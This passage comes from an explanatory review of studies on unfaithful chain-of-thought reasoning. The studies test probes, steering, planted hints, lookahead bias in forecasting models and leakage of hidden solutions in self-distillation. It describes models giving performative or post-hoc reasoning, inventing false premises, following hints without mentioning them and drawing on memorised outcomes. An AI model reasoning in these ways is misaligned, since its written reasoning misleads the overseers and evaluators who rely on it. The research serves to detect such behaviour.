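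Most of the evidence that timing can reveal a shortcut comes from small models with planted shortcuts. The test models had 3 to 4 billion parameters in the ConfLens study, 3 billion in the latency study and up to 14 billion in the TRACE experiments, and many had also been trained with rewards for using the shortcut. The much larger models in *Reasoning Theater* had no shortcut to find but still often committed to an answer early. None of these studies tested whether timing can distinguish a memorised outcome from a quick, legitimate judgement in models that large.

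## Do internal activations show an answer held before the reasoning begins?

The early-answer tests force a model to answer when it would normally keep writing. Researchers can avoid this by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If activations from before the first word of reasoning predict the final answer, the model already had information about that answer when it began to write. That information could be a memory or an ordinary judgement, as with an early forced answer.

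### What a probe reads

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the model from these activations. To train one, researchers run the model on many questions and save the activations at a chosen layer and token. They label each set of activations with what they want to predict, such as the answer the model went on to give. They then train the probe on these examples, without changing the model, and test it on new questions.

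Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They averaged the activations from questions that the model later answered "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

*w* = average for "yes" − average for "no"

The probe scores a new question by the cosine of the angle between its activations and the direction *w*. Suppose the activations contained only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no". Then *w* is their difference, (2, 0). A question with activations (3, 1) scores 0.95 and one with (1, 1) scores 0.71, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to get a "yes".

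### An answer before the first word

Cox and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. None of the five was a reasoning model. They built each probe from 500 questions, tested it on another 500, and read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model started its reasoning:

| Task | Example | AUROC of the probe across the five models | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning (percentage points) |
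|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Does a sentence about an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 |
| Social norms | Is it appropriate to keep things clean? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sports | Is it plausible that the footballer Kylian Mbappé "went in studs up"? | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | Given the order of three books, is the black one leftmost? | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 |

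On two of the tasks, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the model had written anything. The researchers chose the best layer by its score on the test questions, which may make the reported scores slightly too high but can't explain scores close to 1.

Cox and colleagues suggest that the answer is harder to read from the activations on logical deduction because the models work it out during the reasoning. Their results only partly support this. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the answer was much easier to read. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the highest AUROC, while the smaller Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Another possible explanation is that weak models partly guess on logic questions, which would make their answers hard to predict from anything.

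An early answer can also change when the written reasoning argues against it. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with "...". In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models could usually answer without their reasoning. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with a version containing a subtle mistake that pointed to the opposite answer. This changed 52% to 78% of the answers on the anachronism questions, where the probes were nearly perfect.

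### Easy and hard questions in larger models

Boppana and colleagues trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, the two large reasoning models they also forced to answer early. Their task was harder, because the probe had to predict from any point in the model's reasoning which of four options the model would choose. A probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time for R1 on MMLU, the easier of their two question sets. An attention probe, which reads all the tokens so far and learns which to weight most, was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions.

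A more powerful probe might solve the questions itself instead of reading the model's answer. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28%, about chance. Without further training, the MMLU probe for R1 was also 68% accurate on the harder GPQA Diamond questions, though the probe for GPT-OSS was only 51% accurate.

As they did with forced answers, they compared how fast the probe and a monitor reading the text improved during the reasoning. The table shows the difference between the two rates:

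| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Probes show the same pattern as forced answers. When R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the answer the probe could read from R1's activations developed along with the written reasoning.

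Some of R1's text on easy questions did reflect its internal state. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained fewer than half as many changes of direction per step, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", as the others. Written reconsideration therefore tended to accompany internal uncertainty.

An answer that can be read from the activations early in the reasoning does not prove a leak, and neither does an early forced answer. Boppana and colleagues found that the answer could be read earlier in larger models of the R1 family, probably because larger models store more knowledge. Some of R1's early answers could still come from memorised test questions, since MMLU is public. A probe trained to predict the answer would give the same result whether the model used general knowledge or had memorised the question.

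### Does the early signal produce the final answer?

A probe can also predict an answer from information that the model never uses. To test for this, Cox and colleagues steered the models, which means changing their activations while they write. At the probe's chosen layer, they added a multiple of *w* at every token after the prompt:

new activations = activations + α*w*

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". They steered models away from answers that had been correct and counted how many flipped. Any large disturbance can damage a model's reasoning, so as a baseline they also added a change of the same size in a random direction at right angles to *w*, chosen separately for each question. A model disturbed so much that it only guesses would flip about half of its answers.

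Steering along *w* flipped more answers than steering in random directions. The difference was greatest for the two largest models, mainly because random steering affected them less.

Steered models often produced made-up reasons for their new answers. In one sports question, a model changed its answer after writing that the footballer Lionel Messi "is a basketball player". In other cases the reasoning was correct but the final answer contradicted it. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then answered that this was false. Cox and colleagues argue that choosing a false premise to support an answer still requires the ability to reason, and that cases like the limes show an answer changing without support from the written reasoning.

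However, steering clearly also did some general damage. In a sample of 200 steered responses, GPT-5-mini judged that 47 drew a valid conclusion from a false premise, 40 drew an invalid conclusion from true premises, and 108 had both a false premise and an invalid conclusion. These labels are somewhat unstable, since GPT-5-mini repeated only 81.5% of them when it classified the responses again.

Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no" instead of changing an earlier belief, because they steered it at every token, including the answer tokens. Steering only during the reasoning would help separate these effects.

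The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model the researchers tested. The probe predicted its answers with an AUROC above 0.9 only on the anachronism questions, and steering along *w* barely did better than random changes on any task, including that one. Cox and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on the written reasoning. A different steering method might also have worked.

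### Separating influence from agreement

Planted hints provide a more direct test for leakage, because the researchers know what information they added. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions without a hint, then with a hint towards each option in turn. Suppose a model answers A without a hint:

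- If it switches to C when the hint points to C, its response is "motivated".
- If it still answers A when the hint points to C, its response is "resistant".
- If it answers A when the hint points to A, its response is "aligned".

Resistant responses are easy to recognise because the answer doesn't match the hint. Motivated and aligned responses both match it, so someone who sees only the hinted run may not be able to tell them apart. An evaluator has the same problem when a forecast agrees with a leaked outcome that the model might have predicted anyway.

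Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to separate motivated from aligned responses. For two of the three hint types, they first removed every response whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", to test whether the activations reveal an influence that the text does not mention. They compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for the Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama.

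In a harder version of the early test, the probe also had to rule out responses that resisted the hint, since nobody knows at that point whether the model will follow it. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82, which is well above chance, but the probe would still produce many false alarms in an audit.

The comparison with GPT-5-nano gives the probes an advantage. They were trained on thousands of labelled examples with the same model, question set and type of hint, whereas GPT-5-nano was given only a description of the hint. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, and a stronger one might detect more.

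#### Influence or error?

The probes may also have detected signs that an answer was wrong, rather than the hint's influence. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint and is equally likely to follow any hint. Then 80% of its aligned answers are correct, but only about 7% of its motivated answers are, because most hints towards a different option point to a wrong one. Correctness alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.87, so a probe that detects signs of error could look like a good detector of influence. Such a probe would be of little use for detecting leaked outcomes, which are usually true. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave the difference between correct and misleading hints to future work.

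#### The trace of the hint during reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had pointed to. With an expert's hint on MMLU questions, a probe on a middle layer of Qwen-3-8B was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance (25%) midway through and rose to 95% near the end. They interpret this U-shape to mean that the model returns to the hint as it nears its answer.

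The dip means only that the activations at those tokens did not carry the hint in a form the probe could read. The hint remained in the prompt, where the model could access it at any time. The rise at the end does not prove that the hint influenced the answer, because for Qwen and Gemma, probes at the end of the reasoning could usually identify the hinted option even when the model had not chosen it. If a detector finds a leaked outcome in the activations, further evidence is therefore needed to show that the outcome affected the forecast.

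### From known hints to unknown leaks

Probes require access to a model's activations, which evaluators have for open models but not usually for commercial ones. Training a probe also requires labelled examples. Mirtaheri and Belkin could label theirs by removing the hint and asking again, but an evaluator can't remove a memorised outcome this way. The practical alternative is to train a probe on planted hints and hope that it also detects other leaks.

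Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested how well probes transfer between different kinds of unfaithful reasoning. They used a benchmark in which people had judged whether each chain of thought was faithful. About 69% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, and whether the answer was wrong was enough to identify unfaithful chains with an AUROC of 0.696. None of the automatic measures they tested did better, although a language model acting as a judge did. This supports the concern that measures meant to detect unfaithfulness may be detecting errors instead.

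When correct and wrong answers were examined separately, the probes worked on wrong answers for a Llama model and on correct answers for a Qwen model. No direction in the activations was found that marked unfaithful reasoning in both groups.

They also created artificial training examples in two ways. First, they instructed models to give an answer and then justify it. Probes trained on these examples did not transfer to the chains of reasoning that people had judged, whether the answers were correct or wrong. Second, they used hints that changed the model's answer but did not appear in its reasoning. Probes trained on these examples did transfer, but only for some models and question sources. A probe trained on instructed rationalisation may therefore detect the effects of the instruction instead of rationalisation itself. Hints are a better starting point, but a probe trained on them may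 still fail to recognise a memorised outcome.

### Probes on dated forecasts

At least two studies have examined activations on dated forecasting questions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model to predict whether a forecast will turn out to be correct, not whether it contains a leak. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.76. The confidence the model stated afterwards had roughly the same AUROC.

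A leaked outcome, good evidence or an easy question would each make a forecast more likely to be correct. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time otherwise. A high score from the probe wouldn't show whether those articles were permitted on the as-of date.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed one article at a time to see what changed. In 460 cases, the forecast moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs, but the probe's score still tended to move in the same direction as the forecast. They averaged only three responses per prompt, so some of the smaller forecast shifts may be due to chance.

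The probe is less useful for finding leaks than their description of it as a lie detector suggests. The method compares runs with and without the article, so the change in the forecast already shows the article's influence. A detector that worked on a single run would be more useful when the evaluator doesn't know which information to remove.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked for lookahead bias itself. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. On past questions from the prediction market Kalshi, they classified an answer as time-aware if it matched the market's favourite when the question opened, and as lookahead-biased if it matched the eventual outcome but not that favourite. They then looked for features that were active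 more often in one group than the other.

These labels are imperfect, because a forecaster can correctly pick an outsider without knowing the result. The features could also reflect peculiarities of the questions. For example, one candidate feature for lookahead bias turned out to represent "dates like 2023", and the questions came from 2022 and 2023. After the researchers filtered out such features, five candidates remained for Gemma 3 27B, three of them associated with lookahead bias.

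Merchant and Levy then steered the models on other tasks, such as predicting which companies a firm would want to buy. Suppressing the candidate lookahead features had no useful effect, but amplifying features associated with time-awareness reduced the bias. For example, when asked as of January 2021 about Microsoft's likely acquisitions, a model named Activision Blizzard, which Microsoft agreed to buy a year later, in 7 of 8 responses without steering and 3 of 8 with it. Steering did not erase the deal from the model's memory, since the reasoning in one steered response mentioned the deal and stated that it was not yet public in January 2021.

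The features that distinguished apparently biased answers therefore could not be used to turn the bias on or off. The one approach that worked made the model better at respecting the date. Some features lowered the measured bias by confusing the model about which period it was in, so a lower score alone doesn't prove better reasoning about time.

Neither study measured how accurately activations can identify individual forecasts that rely on a memorised outcome. Researchers could test this on models with planted memories, like the twin models that Zhang and Stadie trained on documents with and without the outcomes. They would know which outcomes they had taught the model and could compare its forecasts with those of the twin trained without them. They would still have to check whether the probe works on memories acquired in ordinary training.

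## What happens when models are trained on reasoning guided by the answer?

Developers often use solutions to train a model's reasoning, but the model won't have those solutions during testing. It may then learn to write arguments as if it already knew the answer, and an evaluator who reads its chain of thought could mistake those arguments for the reasoning that led to the answer.

STaR, a training method from 2022, is an early example. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) describes it as the most popular approach of its kind. When the model gets a training question wrong, the developer gives it the correct answer as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads to that answer. The developer then trains the model to produce this reasoning from the question alone.

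Suppose a developer trains a forecaster this way on the Kodak question. The model first predicts that the shares will fall. After the developer reveals that they rose, the model writes a paragraph about how much a $765 million loan means to a struggling company, and the developer trains it on that paragraph as though it were a forecast. The paragraph is a post-hoc rationalisation, but a claim-by-claim audit would find nothing wrong with it, because every fact in it was public on 28 July 2020. Training on such paragraphs isn't necessarily harmful, since some will contain good arguments that the model had overlooked. But the model may also learn to argue confidently for conclusions that the evidence didn't support at the time.

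### Self-distillation with a hidden solution

STaR trains the model on whole pieces of reasoning. On-policy self-distillation, which several groups developed in 2026, provides guidance on every token instead. It uses two copies of the same model, a student that sees only the problem and a teacher that also sees the solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, explain the procedure:

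1. The student reads the problem and writes a response.
2. The teacher reads the problem, the solution and the student's response. Its prompt might contain "What is 3 × 4?", the answer 12 and an instruction to reason independently. It writes nothing, but at each point in the response it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The developer compares these probabilities with the student's and adjusts the student's parameters to bring the two closer together.

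Seeing the solution makes the teacher much more likely to recover from a bad start. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how often a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the right answer when it continued from the beginning of a failed attempt. The student succeeded 37% of the time. The teacher succeeded 77% of the time with the full solution, 61% with only the final answer, and 32% with an unrelated reference text.

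### Why the student can't fully match the teacher

The teacher's predictions change with the solution, but the student has to make the same prediction whatever the hidden solution is. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, show that the training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = *L*\* + *I*(*Y*; *R* | *X*)

Here *X* is the problem and the response so far, *R* is the hidden solution and *Y* is the next token. *L*\* is the gap between the student's prediction and the teacher's average prediction over all the solutions that could go with *X*. Training can shrink this gap to zero. The second term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information the solution adds about the next token once *X* is known, and it doesn't depend on what the student learns.

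For example, suppose a developer trains a forecaster on many questions about companies that have just received large loans, and half of the share prices rise. The teacher sees each outcome and gives "up" a probability of 0.9 when the price rose and 0.1 when it fell. If the student can't tell the two groups apart, its best prediction is 0.5. The remaining loss on each question is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

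An honest forecaster would also predict 0.5, so the mismatch is not itself a leak. But each training question comes with only one outcome, so the student can get its loss below 0.37 on those questions by memorising each one's outcome.

Yang and colleagues argue that training pushes the student in this direction. Each update has one component that moves the student towards the teacher's average prediction and another that depends on the particular solution. The second component averages to zero across solutions, but its effects may not cancel out during training, and it dominates once the student is close to the average. This is a plausible account of how leakage could arise, but experiments are needed to test whether it affects a model's reasoning on new problems.

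### Does the hidden information turn up at test time?

Yang and colleagues found that self-distillation can teach a model to refer to a solution that isn't in its prompt. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters that reads both images and text. In one response, the trained model wrote that "the reference solution" contradicted its calculation. Such references became more frequent over 100 training steps. Accuracy on validation questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The two trends fit the theory that this leakage lowers accuracy, but their timing alone doesn't prove that it caused the decline.

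Benchmark scores are weak evidence of leakage. *CEPO* (2026) reports that two self-distillation methods did worse than the untrained model on four of five benchmarks, and attributes this to leakage. In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, however, one of these methods did slightly better than the untrained model on all five benchmarks, averaging 52.5% against 51.5%.

Penaloza and colleagues looked for leakage in customer-service and travel-planning tasks. Their hidden information came from a stronger model's successful attempts and was either a list of that model's actions, with or without the details of each, or a hint summarising them. In their main method, the teacher writes the training responses itself, and the developer trains teacher and student together. The researchers counted responses that contained any of ten words or phrases, including "hint", "secret" and "correct tool calls".

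As training continued, more of the training responses contained these words, whichever kind of hidden information the teacher had. But when the researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter student without the hidden information, they found no meaningful increase in its use of these words over 300 training steps. These results are compatible because the teacher had the information in its prompt when it wrote the training responses and the student did not.

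The difference from Yang and colleagues' result is harder to explain. Penaloza and colleagues also rewarded the model for completing the task, which may have discouraged it from relying on information it lacked. In their final experiments, they deducted 0.1 from the reward for each listed word as well. The penalty only modestly reduced the mentions in training, but it may have helped keep them out of the student's responses.

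Like the word searches in the hint studies, a keyword count can produce false matches, and it can also miss real leaks. This list doesn't include "reference solution", so it would miss the response that Yang and colleagues quote, and no list of words would catch the paragraph about Kodak's loan.

When tested without the hidden information on new customer-service tasks, the main method's 8-billion-parameter students succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with 24% after ordinary reinforcement learning. So they had learned something useful that didn't depend on that information. But these scores don't show whether the students' written reasoning is faithful.

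### How much of the effect comes from the answer?

If the hidden answer drives the change in the student, replacing it with something irrelevant should remove most of the effect. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tried this on mathematics. The table gives two models' average accuracy on problems from four competitions:

| Training | What the teacher saw | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
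|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| 100 steps | Full solution | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| | Correct answer only | 35.1% | 57.6% |
| | Solution to an unrelated problem | 36.8% | 59.5% |
| 50 steps, only problems with whole-number answers | Correct answer only | 39.9% | 57.4% |
| | Wrong answer, changed by a fixed rule | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| | Wrong answer, changed at random | 40.8% | 56.9% |

Qwen improved at least as much when the teacher saw unrelated solutions or wrong answers as when it saw the correct information. OLMo got worse whatever the teacher saw. Access to the correct answer therefore can't fully explain either result.

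But unrelated solutions do not always help. With training responses limited to 256 tokens, full solutions raised average accuracy across five models by 0.9 percentage points, while unrelated ones lowered it by 0.7. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, each lowered it by 1.0.

Irrelevant text can help partly because the teacher and student may differ in more than access to the solution. Qwen3 models can answer directly or after long "thinking". In another experiment, Li, Xue and colleagues used a thinking teacher to train students that answered directly, then tested the students with thinking turned on. Average accuracy across three models rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. It still rose to 55.4% when they left the solution out of the teacher's prompt, so most of the gain came from the difference in mode.

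Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Qwen3-1.7B in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* With a thinking teacher and a student that answered directly in training, accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the teacher was given no solution, 1.7 points when it was given a wrong answer and 3.1 points when it was given a polished solution. The 1.3-point gain from the polished solution over no solution was not significant after they corrected for testing six kinds of reference.

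But the content of the solution probably matters somewhat. Accuracy was about two points lower with references of the same length from other problems than with genuine ones in both comparisons, each based on a single training run. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, accuracy at step 50 was two points higher when training included complete reasoning traces than when it included no solution. By step 100, the model had fallen below its original accuracy with or without the traces.

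These controls measure how the hidden material affects a score, so they can miss leakage that leaves the score unchanged. For example, a genuine solution might teach a student both a useful method and a habit of assuming the conclusion, and their effects on the score could cancel out. The answer-only control also shortens the teacher's prompt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the worked steps.

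#### Disagreement between teacher and student

In *DemoPSD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare the teacher's and student's probabilities at each token. They treat a large disagreement as a sign that the hidden solution has too much influence, and weaken the teacher's guidance at that token.

However, Li, Xue and colleagues found that information other than the answer can also make the teacher and student disagree. They varied the information given to the teacher while keeping the student's responses fixed. Averaged over ten models, the divergence between teacher and student was 0.108 with the full solution, 0.054 with an unrelated solution and only 0.016 with the correct answer alone. The unrelated solution changed the teacher's predictions more than three times as much as the answer did. A researcher who uses disagreement to find leakage should therefore compare it with the disagreement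 that unrelated text of similar length produces.

### Less hesitation

The student may also learn to sound too certain. Someone who already knows the answer has less reason to write "wait" or check a step, and a student trained to imitate that confidence may not check its steps when it should. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that the teacher lowered the probability of words like "wait" on average with all six kinds of reference.

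The researchers found less evidence that this explains the student's performance. The teacher discouraged these words both in setups where the student improved and in those where it got worse. When they removed or reduced the training signal at those words, the student used them about as often as before and its accuracy did not improve.

The teacher's mode also affects how often the model hesitates. Li, Xue and colleagues found "wait" in 31.6% of Qwen3-4B's direct responses before training. The share rose to 47.0% after training with a thinking teacher and fell to 18.2% after training with a teacher that answered directly, although both teachers saw the solution. An evaluator who takes a lack of hesitation to mean that the model already knew the answer could therefore mistake a habit from training for a leak.

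### Were the test questions used in training?

A test without the hidden information is fair only if its questions are new to the model. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied whether someone can tell which problems and solutions a developer used in this kind of training, mainly for students with a separate, larger teacher. The obvious check is whether the student assigns an unusually high probability to the reference answer. For a 1.7-billion-parameter mathematics model, this check had an AUROC of 0.516, barely above chance.

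Their own method has the student write eight new responses to the problem. It then compares the probability the student gives each token with the highest probability given by any of eight other models trained without that problem. This method had an AUROC of 0.916 for the same student. The responses contained traces of the training problems, even though the probability of the reference answer showed almost nothing about which problems were used in training. After self-distillation, the traces were weaker but still detectable, and they grew with further training.

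This method detects that a problem was in the training set, but it doesn't show that the student remembers or uses its solution. It also requires comparison models, and an outside evaluator may not have suitable data to train them.

A developer might train a forecaster on questions that resolved after its stated training cutoff, using a teacher model that sees the outcomes. Those outcomes can leak into the forecaster's parameters even if the forecaster never reads them. An evaluator who relied on the stated cutoff would treat these questions as free of leakage, so the developer's records would be more useful for a backtest than the cutoff.
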